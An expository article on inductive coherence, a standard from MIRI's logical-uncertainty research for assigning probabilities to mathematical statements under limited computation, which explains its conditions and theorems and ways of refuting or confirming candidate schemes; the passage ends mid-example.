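# Inductive coherence as a standard for reasoning about logical facts with limited computation

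## Why ordinary probability leaves no room for doubt about a computation

Inductive coherence is a standard for probabilities on mathematical statements. It applies when a reasoner must assign a probability to a statement that logic already settles, such as a claim about a program's output, before it has time to work out the answer. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced it in *Inductive Coherence* (2016). They started from an older standard, coherence, which applies the usual laws of probability to sentences of logic. Coherence is too demanding for any reasoner with limited computing time, but the obvious way of relaxing it imposes almost no constraints.

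Suppose a program called prg accepts a whole number and returns either 0 or 1. A reasoner has the source code, knows that the input is 7, and must judge within an hour what the output will be, but running prg on 7 would take a year. Nothing about the program is random, and its output follows from what the reasoner knows, but the reasoner doesn't yet know the output. A probability between 0 and 1 seems the right response, and people act on such estimates all the time. MIRI's April 2016 blog post *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes a choice between quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods of sorting a list. Quicksort usually runs faster, but it may not on the dataset at hand. One could time both, but that would sort the list and make the choice unnecessary.

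*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about an output. Someone who knows the algorithm may not know the input, because it depends on a coin toss that nobody saw. This is empirical uncertainty, and only an observation can remove it. Someone who knows both the algorithm and the input may still not have worked out the result, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. This is logical uncertainty, and they can remove it just by thinking.

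In ordinary probability theory, an event is a set of possible worlds, and its probability is the total weight of those worlds. "The coin fell heads" holds in some worlds and fails in others, so its probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, but a claim about a digit of π holds in every world or in none. Gaifman and Snir (1982) build this into their framework in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. Their worlds all share the same arithmetic and differ only in empirical matters, such as how the tosses came out, so every purely arithmetical sentence has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

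We need a few ideas from logic to see whether this problem comes only from how the worlds were chosen or is more general.

### Theories, proofs and programs

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms in a formal language. Throughout, T stands for one fixed theory, such as Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms govern addition and multiplication on the whole numbers and include the principle of mathematical induction. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a theorem is a sentence that has a proof. T must be consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction, and some program must be able to list its axioms.

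Since checking a proof is mechanical, a program can also list every theorem of T by going through all possible proofs in order of length and printing the last line of each valid one. If a sentence has not yet appeared on the list, it may have a long proof or none at all, and no program can determine which in every case. For some sentences, neither the sentence nor its negation ever appears, and logicians call these sentences independent of T. For Peano Arithmetic, the best-known example is the arithmetical sentence that expresses Peano Arithmetic's own consistency.

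A program here means a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. It can compute whatever an ordinary computer can, and it may halt and give an output or run forever. A machine runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on a task of size n stays below some fixed power of n, up to a constant factor. Polynomial time is the usual formal criterion for whether a computation is feasible. At n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰.

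The relevant theories are strong enough to describe computations, so "prg outputs 0 on input n" is a sentence of T's language. Writing that sentence takes only a description of prg and the numeral n, but finding out whether it is true may take as long as running the program.

### Coherence

Let P be a function that gives every sentence of the language a number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call P coherent with respect to T if it meets two conditions:

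1. If φ is a theorem of T, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The other familiar laws follow. A sentence and its negation exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. A sentence is also never more probable than anything it implies. Suppose T proves "if φ then ψ". Then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so their probabilities sum to the probability of "φ or not ψ", which is at most 1. Hence P(φ) ≤ 1 − P(not ψ) = P(ψ).

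Garrabrant and colleagues credit Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) with a more pictorial way to understand the definition. Suppose we label every sentence of the language true or false, keeping the labels consistent with T and with each other. The sentences labeled true form a complete consistent extension of T. There are many such extensions because T has independent sentences. Gaifman showed that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of them, with P(φ) equal to the total weight of the extensions in which φ is true.

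For example, let B be the sentence "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", and let A be the stronger sentence "Peano Arithmetic with B added as an axiom is consistent". A implies B, so the complete consistent extensions of Peano Arithmetic fall into three groups: those with both A and B, those with B only, and those with neither. If these groups have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.9, and "if A then B" has probability 1, as a theorem should. Any other weights that sum to 1 would also satisfy the two conditions on these sentences.

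It is easy to see that a mixture is always coherent. A theorem is true in every extension and so collects all the weight, and two sentences that exclude each other are never true in the same extension, so their weights add. For the other direction, list the sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and picture a tree that branches at each one into "true" and "false". P gives a weight to every finite path, namely the probability of the conjunction of the choices along it, and each weight splits exactly between the two continuations. A path that contradicts T has weight 0. The weights on finite paths then fix a probability measure on the infinite ones, and all of that measure falls on complete consistent extensions. (There may be uncountably many of these, each with weight 0 taken singly. "Weighted mixture" has to be read as it would be for a point picked at random on a line.)

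So coherence does leave room for doubt, but only where the extensions disagree, and they disagree only about independent sentences.

### Why every halting program gets probability 0 or 1

Suppose prg halts on input 7 after a trillion steps and outputs 0. A record of the machine's state after each step can be turned into a proof in T of the sentence "prg outputs 0 on input 7", because each line follows from the one before by a rule in the machine's table, and T is strong enough to verify each such move. The proof may be enormous, but coherence requires every theorem to have probability 1, however long its proof. So this sentence has probability 1, and "prg outputs 1 on input 7" has probability 0. A reasoner with coherent probabilities therefore has no doubt about the program's output on 7, whether or not anyone has run it.

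*Logical Induction* makes the same point briefly. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. It is then provable, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A statement is never more probable than what it implies, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Bayes' theorem doesn't help, because conditioning on new evidence never changes a probability that starts at 0 or 1.

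Even reasonable people can fall short of this standard. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) gives Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century mathematician who wrongly believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Combined with his other beliefs about multiplication and primes, this belief implies that 0 = 1. Coherence presupposes what is usually called logical omniscience, and philosophers had long complained that avoiding a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money in every possible case) requires it too.

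The argument covers programs that halt. If a program runs forever, the statement "This program never halts" can be true and still independent of T, and then a coherent P may give it a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that, with Peano Arithmetic as T, a coherent P must give probability 1 to all true statements about the behaviour of computations. The exception for programs that run forever does not apply to prg, which halts.

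A second difficulty is that no program can compute a coherent P. It is tempting to think that a fast enough computer could at least imitate the omniscient reasoner, by running every program to the end and reporting what happened. But some programs have no end, and P must return a number for those as well. A short argument shows that no cleverness gets round this. Suppose that some program does compute a coherent P. Build a new program d that does the following:

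- It obtains its own source code, which a standard theorem of computability theory allows.
- It computes P("d outputs 0").
- If the result is above 1/2 it outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0.

Since P is computable, d halts. If d outputs 0, then T proves that it does, so P("d outputs 0") = 1, and by its rule d should have output 1. If d outputs 1, then T proves that, so P("d outputs 0") = 0, and d should have output 0. Both cases are impossible, so no such program for P exists. The same argument rules out a program that only estimates P to within 1/4, since d could use the estimates instead.

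### Coherence in the limit

Even if no program can assign coherent probabilities, one may be able to approach them. An approximation scheme is an algorithm that takes a step number n and a sentence φ and outputs a rational number P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. It is like a reasoner who revises every opinion once a day and has more computing time each day. The scheme is coherent in the limit if, for every sentence φ, P_n(φ) converges to a value P_∞(φ) as n grows, and the assignment P_∞ is coherent.

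The program d does not rule this out. Applying the same construction to a single step n gives a program whose output the scheme misjudges at that step, but the scheme can correct the mistake at later steps.

Demski showed that the idea can be made to work by building a theory at random. The procedure starts with a list of the axioms of T (Demski's own version starts with an empty list). It then repeatedly draws a random sentence from a simple grammar that favours short ones, and adds the sentence to the list unless it contradicts what is already there. This continues forever, and the probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up on the list. Theorems of T never contradict the list, so each one eventually gets on with probability 1. For any other sentence, either it or its negation eventually gets on, but never both. The finished list is therefore a complete consistent extension of T, and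 the probabilities of the possible lists are the weights in Gaifman's theorem.

Nobody can carry out this procedure as it stands, because no program can always tell whether sentences contradict each other. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time t, removes the latest sentence if it finds one, and stops when φ or its negation is on the list. It then raises t and starts a new list. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so the chance of missing one shrinks towards zero as t grows, and the share of lists that contain φ approaches the desired probability.

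Some coherent assignments cannot be approached like this. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) adds a condition that ties the probability of "every x has property F" to the probabilities of ever longer lists of instances. According to *Logical Induction*, Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that the assignment Hutter's group proposed has no computable approximation. Demski's random theories avoid that problem, but Demski acknowledges that a generalisation's probability need not rise to 1 as more and more of its instances prove true.

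There is also no general way to tell how close P_n(φ) is to its limit. If a program could compute, for each φ, a step after which P_n(φ) stays within 1/4 of its limit, that program and the scheme together would supply the estimate that d needs, and the same contradiction would follow. A reasoner who sees P_n(φ) = 0.8 at some step cannot in general know whether the value is close to its limit or will soon fall sharply.

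A guarantee about only the limit is no use to a reasoner who has an hour. The limit does not depend on any finite number of terms, so one could replace the first billion values of P_n(φ) with anything and P_∞(φ) would stay the same. And since each sentence may take a different amount of time to settle, the values for a sentence about a program may settle only after the program has finished running.

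One possible repair is to require that P_n give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues rejected this because a scheme could meet the requirement and still output arbitrary numbers for a sentence until a proof is found. For the sentence about prg, the available proof is the line-by-line record of a year's computation, so the requirement doesn't constrain the sentence's probability until n reaches the length of that record or of some shorter proof.

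Yet the reasoner can see from the source code within minutes that the program returns only one number, so "prg outputs 0 on input 7" and "prg outputs 1 on input 7" cannot both be true. Assigning probability 0.9 to each would be a mistake today, whatever the output proves to be next year. Coherence in the limit does not rule out this mistake. Ruling it out requires a condition on P_n that applies to such patterns before the proof is found.

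## The three conditions and what follows from them

On input 7, as on every other input, "prg outputs 0" and "prg outputs 1" exclude each other. *Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) therefore puts its conditions on infinite sequences of sentences rather than on single sentences. The paper and its criterion were later renamed *Inductive Coherence* and "inductive coherence". The older name comes from a forum post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions*, which called for both coherent limits and a limiting process that "respects relations between sentences as well".

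### The definition

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is efficiently computable if some Turing machine prints the sentences in order and finishes φ_n in time polynomial in n. The time limit depends on n itself, not its number of digits, so a limit of n³ steps allows a billion steps to reach the thousandth sentence. A list of sentences is a partition of truth if T proves that exactly one of them is true.

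An approximation scheme is inductively coherent with respect to T if it meets three conditions:

1. *Contradiction.* P_n(⊥) tends to 0 as n grows.
2. *Convergence.* P_n(φ_n) converges whenever (φ_n) is efficiently computable and T proves that each sentence in it implies the next.
3. *Partition.* P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n) tends to 1 whenever (φ_n), (ψ_n) and (χ_n) are efficiently computable and, for every n, the three sentences φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n are a partition of truth.

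The contradiction condition is a weak requirement. Most of the consequences come from the partition condition, which concerns triples because a condition on pairs alone would not make probabilities additive. The convergence condition prevents the probabilities of a sequence of ever weaker claims from oscillating forever.

It isn't obvious that any algorithm can meet all three conditions. In August 2015, the forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Uniform Coherence 2* listed this as an open question, and *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* answered it with a proof credited mainly to Fallenstein.

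### A program that outputs 0, 1 or neither

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program f that takes a whole number n and outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. For every n, the sentences "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f(n) is neither 0 nor 1" are a partition of truth. Writing these sentences down doesn't require running f, so all three sequences are efficiently computable however slow f is.

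The numbers in the table are invented. Suppose that whenever f halts on n, it takes far longer than the time available to the scheme by step n, so none of these values comes from running f(n).

| Step n | P_n(f(n) = 0) | P_n(f(n) = 1) | P_n(neither) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
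| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

At step 1, the scheme assigns probability 0.9 to each of two mutually exclusive outputs. The partition condition requires the sum of all three probabilities in the partition to approach 1 and stay near it, and by step 1,000 the sum is close to 1. Since the third probability is never negative, the first two must then add up to at most about 1.

The estimates in a single column need not converge to meet the condition, because each row concerns a different input and f may output 0 on one and 1 on the next. The scheme can also meet the condition without picking the right output. If f(10,000) turns out to be 0, then 0.28 was a poor estimate, but the three estimates were still consistent with each other.

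### Why the question changes with the step

The probabilities P_n(φ_k) form a grid with one row for each sentence φ_k of a sequence and one column for each step n. Coherence in the limit concerns the rows, specifically the limit of P_n(φ) for a fixed sentence φ as n grows. The conditions above concern the diagonal entries P₁(φ₁), P₂(φ₂), P₃(φ₃) and so on, where the sentence changes at each step.

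Another post in the same forum series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Introduction*, explains why rows are the wrong place to look. A machine that searches through all possible proofs will eventually give probability 1 or 0 to any sentence that T proves or refutes, so its long-run behavior on one sentence doesn't show how it reasons before it finds the proof. The post's solution is to ask harder questions as the machine gets more time. Its example uses digits of π at positions that grow too fast for the machine to compute the digits in the time allowed.

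The scheme may lack a proof of φ_n at step n no matter how large n gets. Suppose φ_n is a claim about f(n), and running f(n) takes longer than the time the scheme has by step n, by a margin that grows with n. Then the scheme has not finished running f(n) at step n, whether n is 10 or 10¹⁰. If P_n(φ_n) still follows a pattern from some point on, the scheme cannot have produced that pattern by waiting for each answer.

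MIRI informally describes the guarantee as recognising a pattern "before too long". Formally, once n is large enough, the probabilities respect the nth instance of the pattern by step n.

### Equivalent claims

The first theorem in the paper is about two ways of making the same claim. If (φ_n) and (ψ_n) are efficiently computable, and for every n, T proves φ_n and ψ_n equivalent, then P_n(φ_n) − P_n(ψ_n) tends to 0.

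For the proof, compare both sentences with the negation of φ_n. Exactly one of φ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥ is true. Since ψ_n agrees with φ_n, exactly one of ψ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥ is true as well. The sequence of negations is efficiently computable, because adding "not" to a sentence takes almost no time, and so is the sequence that repeats ⊥. The partition condition therefore gives two sums that both tend to 1:

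- P_n(φ_n) + P_n(not φ_n) + P_n(⊥)
- P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(not φ_n) + P_n(⊥)

Subtracting one from the other leaves P_n(φ_n) − P_n(ψ_n), which must tend to 0.

For example, suppose f halts on every input and g is a rewritten version of f that always gives the same output. For each n, running both programs gives a proof in T that "f(n) = 0" and "g(n) = 0" are equivalent, but the length of the shortest such proof may grow faster than exponentially with n. The theorem still requires the difference between the two probabilities at step n to approach zero as n grows, though both probabilities may keep rising and falling from one input to the next.

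### Easily generated theorems

If (φ_n) is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems of T, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. This is the paper's second theorem, and its proof uses only the triple φ_n, ⊥, ⊥. Exactly one of the three is true, since φ_n is a theorem and ⊥ is false, so P_n(φ_n) + 2P_n(⊥) tends to 1 by the partition condition. P_n(⊥) tends to 0 by the contradiction condition, so P_n(φ_n) tends to 1.

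If T refutes every φ_n, then the negations are theorems and their probabilities tend to 1. The probabilities of φ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥ must sum to 1 in the limit, so P_n(φ_n) tends to 0.

True claims about the output of a halting program are theorems, so if a fast method exists for writing such claims down, their diagonal probabilities must tend to 1. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program, prg, that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though T has no proof that it does so on every input. For any particular n, T can prove "prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n", since this can be checked by running prg on n. These sentences are quick to write, so their diagonal probabilities tend to 1 even if running prg on n takes longer than the age of the universe.

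The probability of the general claim, "prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input", need not tend to 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) gives an example from logic in which φ_n is the statement that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with length up to n. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it can prove each φ_n by checking the finitely many candidates, so with Peano Arithmetic as T, P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. But the claim that φ_n holds for every n is the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, which is independent of Peano Arithmetic.

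The probability of the nth instance goes to 1 as n grows, but the probability of the generalisation may stay below 1 by a fixed amount. The generalisation is a single sentence that T does not prove, so it never appears in a sequence of theorems. One commenter on Garrabrant's post took the result to mean that the scheme must become certain of every true sentence, and a reply corrected this.

### Why polynomial time

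The conditions limit how long a sequence may take to generate, but not how long the scheme may take over a step. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that computing P_n(φ) for a single sentence may take exponential time or worse. The program d from the previous section shows why some such imbalance is unavoidable, even in a standard for reasoners with limited computing power.

For each n, let d_n be the version of d that uses P_n. It outputs 1 if P_n("d_n outputs 0") is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Since d_n halts, either "d_n outputs 0" or "d_n outputs 1" is a theorem. Call that theorem θ_n. What is P_n(θ_n)?

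- If d_n outputs 0, then θ_n is "d_n outputs 0", and by the program's own rule P_n(θ_n) is at most 1/2.
- If d_n outputs 1, then P_n("d_n outputs 0") is above 1/2. The two sentences and ⊥ are a partition of truth, so their probabilities add up to nearly 1 once n is large. That leaves at most slightly more than 1/2 for θ_n.

In both cases P_n(θ_n) stays well away from 1. But if (θ_n) were efficiently computable, P_n(θ_n) would tend to 1 by the theorem on easily generated theorems. So if the scheme is inductively coherent, (θ_n) cannot be efficiently computable.

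A program can compute θ_n by running d_n and reading the answer. If the conditions covered every computable sequence, they would cover (θ_n), and no scheme could meet them. The conditions must therefore be limited to some of the computable sequences. Running d_n takes little more time than computing one value of P_n. If every step of the scheme ran in polynomial time, (θ_n) would be efficiently computable and the same contradiction would follow. An inductively coherent scheme must therefore be slower than the methods whose patterns it must follow.

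Allowing each step a long running time does not make the criterion easy to meet by brute force. For any computable limit on the running time of step n, some program takes longer than that on input n but still halts. Claims about its output are short and quick to write, so the conditions still apply to them.

The limit is set at polynomial time for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the same choice in *Logical Induction*. They write that a stricter limit such as n² would give a less capable reasoner with a better running time, but they prefer polynomial time because it has useful closure properties. For example, one of the proofs below joins the first n sentences of a sequence with "or". If printing the nth sentence takes up to n² steps, the joined sentence can be on the order of n³ symbols long, which exceeds the stricter limit but is still polynomial.

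The polynomial limit also allows sequences built from the output of slower machines. Suppose a machine prints theorems but needs exponentially more time for each one. At step n, take the last theorem it finished within its first n operations, or "0 = 0" if there is none. This sequence is efficiently computable and repeats each theorem until the next one is ready, so its diagonal probabilities tend to 1. A slow machine's theorems are therefore treated like a fast machine's, counted from the step at which each one appears. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Uniform Coherence 2* builds this waiting rule into the definition and drops the polynomial limit, which allows more time to recognise patterns that take longer to express.

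### Partitions of any size

The partition condition is stated for three sentences, but it constrains partitions of any fixed size k. Suppose that k sequences of sentences are efficiently computable and that for every n, T proves that exactly one of the k sentences in position n is true, even if it proves none of them individually. By the third theorem, the k diagonal probabilities then add up to 1 in the limit.

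For k = 1 this is the result on easily generated theorems. For k = 2, add ⊥ to the pair to make a triple, and for k = 3 it is the partition condition itself. The first new case is k = 4. Let h be a program that halts on every input, and sort its outputs by their last two binary digits. Let α_n, β_n, γ_n and δ_n say that h(n) ends in 00, 01, 10 and 11. From these four sentences, make three shorter lists:

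- List A: α_n, β_n, "γ_n or δ_n"
- List B: γ_n, δ_n, "neither γ_n nor δ_n"
- List C: "γ_n or δ_n", "neither γ_n nor δ_n"

Each list is a partition of truth with at most three members, so the probabilities in each add up to 1 in the limit. If we add the sums for A and B and subtract the sum for C, the probabilities of "γ_n or δ_n" and "neither γ_n nor δ_n" cancel. This leaves P_n(α_n) + P_n(β_n) + P_n(γ_n) + P_n(δ_n), which tends to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

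The same argument extends to larger partitions by induction. Joining the last two of k sentences with "or" gives a list of k − 1 sentences, for which the result already holds, and lists B and C then extend it to all k sentences.

The errors accumulate. If the sums for A, B and C are each within 0.01 of 1, the sum of the four probabilities is guaranteed only to be within 0.03 of 1, and each further sentence can add another 0.02 to the error. For a fixed k this doesn't matter, because all the errors shrink to 0. The proof does not cover a partition that grows with n, such as one sentence for each possible output from 0 to n.

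### Endless lists of rivals

Suppose q is a program with no input that runs for a very long time and then prints a whole number. At most one sentence in the infinite sequence "q outputs 1", "q outputs 2", "q outputs 3" and so on is true. According to the paper's fourth theorem, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0 if (φ_n) is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and T proves that any two of them exclude each other.

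For the proof, let ψ_n be the sentence "at least one of φ₁, …, φ_n is true", and let ρ_n be the sentence "at least one of φ₁, …, φ_{n−1} is true". No sentence comes before φ₁, so ρ₁ is ⊥. Both sequences are efficiently computable.

1. Each ψ_n implies the next, because the next one only adds another way to be true. By the convergence condition, P_n(ψ_n) tends to some number p.
2. The sentences ψ_n, "not ψ_n" and ⊥ are a partition of truth, so P_n(not ψ_n) tends to 1 − p.
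3. Each ρ_n also implies the next, so P_n(ρ_n) converges too. Its limit is again p, for a reason given below.
4. The sentences ρ_n, φ_n and "not ψ_n" are a partition of truth: either an earlier sentence is true, or φ_n is, or none of the first n is. So P_n(ρ_n) + P_n(φ_n) + P_n(not ψ_n) tends to 1. Two of these probabilities tend to p and 1 − p, so P_n(φ_n) tends to 0.

The paper's proof assumes without argument that the limits in step 3 are equal. This can be proved using a mixed sequence with ψ_n at every even position and ρ_n at every odd one. Since ρ₃ is the same sentence as ψ₂, ρ₅ the same as ψ₄, and so on, the mixed sequence is ⊥, ψ₂, ψ₂, ψ₄, ψ₄, and so on. Each member implies the next, so the diagonal probabilities converge. They equal P_n(ψ_n) at even steps and P_n(ρ_n) at odd steps. Since a convergent sequence has only one limit, the two limits are equal.

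The argument needs the convergence condition. A sum over finitely many rivals would not be enough, because the diagonal includes each rival's probability only once, at that rival's own step. Without the condition, a scheme could give each new rival probability 1/2 at its step and then lower it to make room for the next. The condition makes the total probability of all the rivals so far converge to p, so the probability left for each new rival goes to 0.

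If q eventually prints 5, the probability of "q outputs 5" still rises to 1 as the steps go on. That sentence is on the diagonal only at step 5, so it doesn't affect the limit along the diagonal.

### Why the limit is coherent

Inductive coherence implies coherence in the limit. This may be surprising, since the definition covers only sequences that a machine can generate quickly, while coherence applies to every sentence. The proof, given for the fifth theorem, uses constant sequences. For any sentence φ, the sequence φ, φ, φ, … is efficiently computable because a machine can just keep printing φ, and on this sequence the diagonal is the same as the row.

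Every sentence implies itself, so the convergence condition applies to the constant sequence φ, φ, φ, … and P_n(φ) has a limit P_∞(φ). This limit lies between 0 and 1 because every P_n(φ) does. The two conditions for coherence still need to be proved.

If φ is a theorem, its constant sequence is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so P_∞(φ) = 1. Next, suppose T proves that φ and ψ are not both true. Then φ, ψ and "neither φ nor ψ" are a partition of truth, and so are "φ or ψ", "neither φ nor ψ" and ⊥. Applied to the constant sequences, the partition condition gives:

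- P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ) + P_∞(neither φ nor ψ) = 1
- P_∞(φ or ψ) + P_∞(neither φ nor ψ) = 1

The contradiction condition has removed ⊥ from the second line. Subtracting gives P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ), as coherence requires.

In the earliest forum version, the machine took only the number of a sentence and returned a single probability. It had no separate step number, so to give a sentence ψ more time, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions* replaced it with longer and longer equivalents, first "not not ψ", then "not not not not ψ", and so on. A scheme that takes a step number as well as a sentence doesn't need this rewriting.

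The theorem guarantees coherence with respect to T, and a stronger guarantee about truth is impossible. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, every arithmetical truth has probability 1, whether or not T proves it. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, use Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth to prove that no such formula defines these probabilities either. The limit of a program's outputs is always definable in arithmetic, so no approximation scheme can converge to these probabilities. When Mercier and colleagues base the probabilities on provability instead, they find assignments that, like P_∞, are definable in arithmetic but that no program can compute.

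### One starting point for a whole sequence

Under coherence in the limit, each theorem in a sequence (φ_n) has its own step after which its probability stays above, say, 0.99. Inductive coherence adds a single step N for the whole sequence, such that P_n(φ_n) is above 0.99 for every n ≥ N.

Coherence in the limit is a much weaker condition than inductive coherence. It allows a scheme to give a new theorem probability 0 at every step, which inductive coherence rules out. Let φ_k be the theorem "prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input k". Any scheme that is coherent in the limit can be changed to give φ_k probability 0 at every step up to and including step k, with all other values left alone. Each sentence's probability changes at only finitely many steps, so the new scheme is still coherent in the limit, even though P_n(φ_n) = 0 for every n.

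For each fast method of generating theorems, there is a starting point N after which its theorems get high probability as quickly as the method generates them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this gain as a uniform bound for all quickly identifiable theorems, which is correct for one method, or for a finite number of methods if N is the latest of their starting points. But no single N works for every method. At any late step n, the theorem θ_n about the program d_n has a probability of at most about 1/2. A machine that prints θ_n again and again is fast and prints only theorems, but its starting point must come after n. Since n can be as large as one likes, the starting points have no common upper limit, and the definition doesn't limit how late the one for a given method may be.

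## How to check a candidate and where candidates fail

The definition of inductive coherence covers infinitely many sequences and, for each one, infinitely many steps, so showing that a scheme meets or fails it requires a mathematical proof. Refuting a scheme is usually much easier than confirming one, because it takes only one sequence on which the scheme fails.

### What a refutation needs

Each condition requires some quantity to settle down as n grows. A scheme breaks the condition if the quantity misses by a fixed margin at infinitely many steps. A refutation therefore exhibits one of the following:

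- *Contradiction.* A margin, such as 0.01, that P_n(⊥) exceeds at infinitely many steps.
- *Convergence.* An efficiently computable sequence (φ_n) in which T proves that each sentence implies the next, and two numbers a < b such that P_n(φ_n) is below a at infinitely many steps and above b at infinitely many others.
- *Partition.* Three efficiently computable sequences whose nth members always form a partition of truth, and a margin by which the sum of their diagonal probabilities misses 1 at infinitely many steps.

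A scheme whose sums miss 1 by 1/n at step n still passes, because the error eventually falls below any fixed margin. A scheme whose sums miss by 0.5 for the first billion steps and equal 1 after that also passes.

A scheme also fails to be inductively coherent if it lacks a property that inductive coherence implies. For example, given any efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, the probability that an inductively coherent scheme gives φₙ at step n must converge to 1. A simple proof-search scheme, invented here as an illustration, reads every proof in T of at most 2ⁿ symbols at step n. It gives φ probability 1 if one of them proves φ, 0 if one refutes φ, and 1/2 otherwise.

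To refute this scheme, let G_n be the sentence "No proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols proves this sentence". A sentence can refer to itself for much the same reason that a program can obtain its own source code. If G_n had a proof that short, G_n would be false, and T would also prove its negation, since the short proof can be verified within T. T would then be inconsistent. Since T is consistent, G_n has no such proof and is therefore true. T also proves G_n, through a check of the finitely many short candidates, but that proof has more than 2ⁿ symbols.

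So every G_n is a theorem, and writing it down takes almost no time, because only the number n changes. At step n the scheme finds neither a proof nor a refutation of G_n and gives it probability 1/2, so the diagonal stays at 1/2 instead of approaching 1. Searching longer proofs doesn't help, because we can put the new search limit into the sentence.

A quicker check is sometimes enough, because any scheme with incoherent limits is not inductively coherent. The proof-search scheme fails this check too. It gives 1/2 forever to every independent sentence, so the limits of three independent sentences that form a partition of truth add up to 3/2 instead of 1. The argument about the programs d_n also rules out any scheme whose every step runs in polynomial time, whatever its values.

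### What a confirmation needs

Confirming a scheme requires proving the conditions for every sequence they cover. The contradiction condition concerns only ⊥, but the other two require an argument about an arbitrary sequence or triple of sequences. That argument can assume only that some machine prints the sentences quickly and that T proves the stated relation between them for each n. Garrabrant's proof for the modified version of Demski's scheme, for example, starts with three unspecified machines and builds a fourth that prints, for each step, the claim that exactly one of their three sentences is true.

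Running a scheme and recording its values can't show whether it is inductively coherent, because any finite table of probabilities is compatible with both passing and failing. If we copy the table into an inductively coherent scheme, overwriting the values at those steps, the scheme still passes, because finitely many steps don't affect a limit. If we copy the same table into a scheme that gives every sentence probability 0.9 at all other steps, the result fails, because P_n(⊥) stays at 0.9 after the table ends. A table would be more informative if the definition set a deadline for a scheme to start respecting a pattern, but it doesn't.

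No program can decide from source code whether each possible scheme is inductively coherent, so checking a candidate requires a proof suited to it. For any program r, we can build a scheme that copies an inductively coherent one until r halts, then gives every sentence probability 0.9. This scheme is inductively coherent exactly when r runs forever. A program that could check every scheme could therefore tell, for every r, whether r halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

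### A scheme that misjudges each theorem once

The next candidate, Q, is also an illustration rather than a published result. It modifies an inductively coherent scheme P, which Garrabrant and colleagues proved exists. At step n, Q gives the theorem "n = n" probability 0.5 and otherwise copies P. A program can compute Q, since it only has to compare the sentence it receives with "n = n" before running P.

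Each sentence on the list has an unusual value at only one step, so the changes do not affect any limit, as with the altered scheme in the previous section, which gave each new theorem probability 0. Q is therefore coherent in the limit.

But on the diagonal, Q gives "n = n" probability 0.5 at every n. Under the definition, "n = n", ⊥ and ⊥ are a partition of truth, so their probabilities should add up to 1 in the limit, yet they add up to 0.5. Q also breaks the convergence condition. The sequence with "0 = 0" at odd positions and "n = n" at even ones contains only theorems, so each member implies the next, but its diagonal is close to 1 at odd steps and equal to 0.5 at even steps.

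The construction requires the theorems to be distinct. If we repeated "1 = 1" forever and assigned it 0.5 at every step, its probability would converge to 0.5 instead of 1, so coherence in the limit would fail too.

Q's fault would be much harder to detect if Q made the change only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Q would misjudge only six theorems in the first million steps, but it would still fail because the errors never end. It would also pass on every sequence that contains the altered values only finitely many times. Tests on a thousand well-chosen sequences could miss the fault, so a confirmation has to cover every sequence.

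### A scheme that passes on pairs but fails on triples

Q's limits are coherent. A second illustration has incoherent limits, but it would satisfy a weaker definition that used pairs of sentences in place of triples. Start again with an inductively coherent scheme and replace every probability x with

s(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

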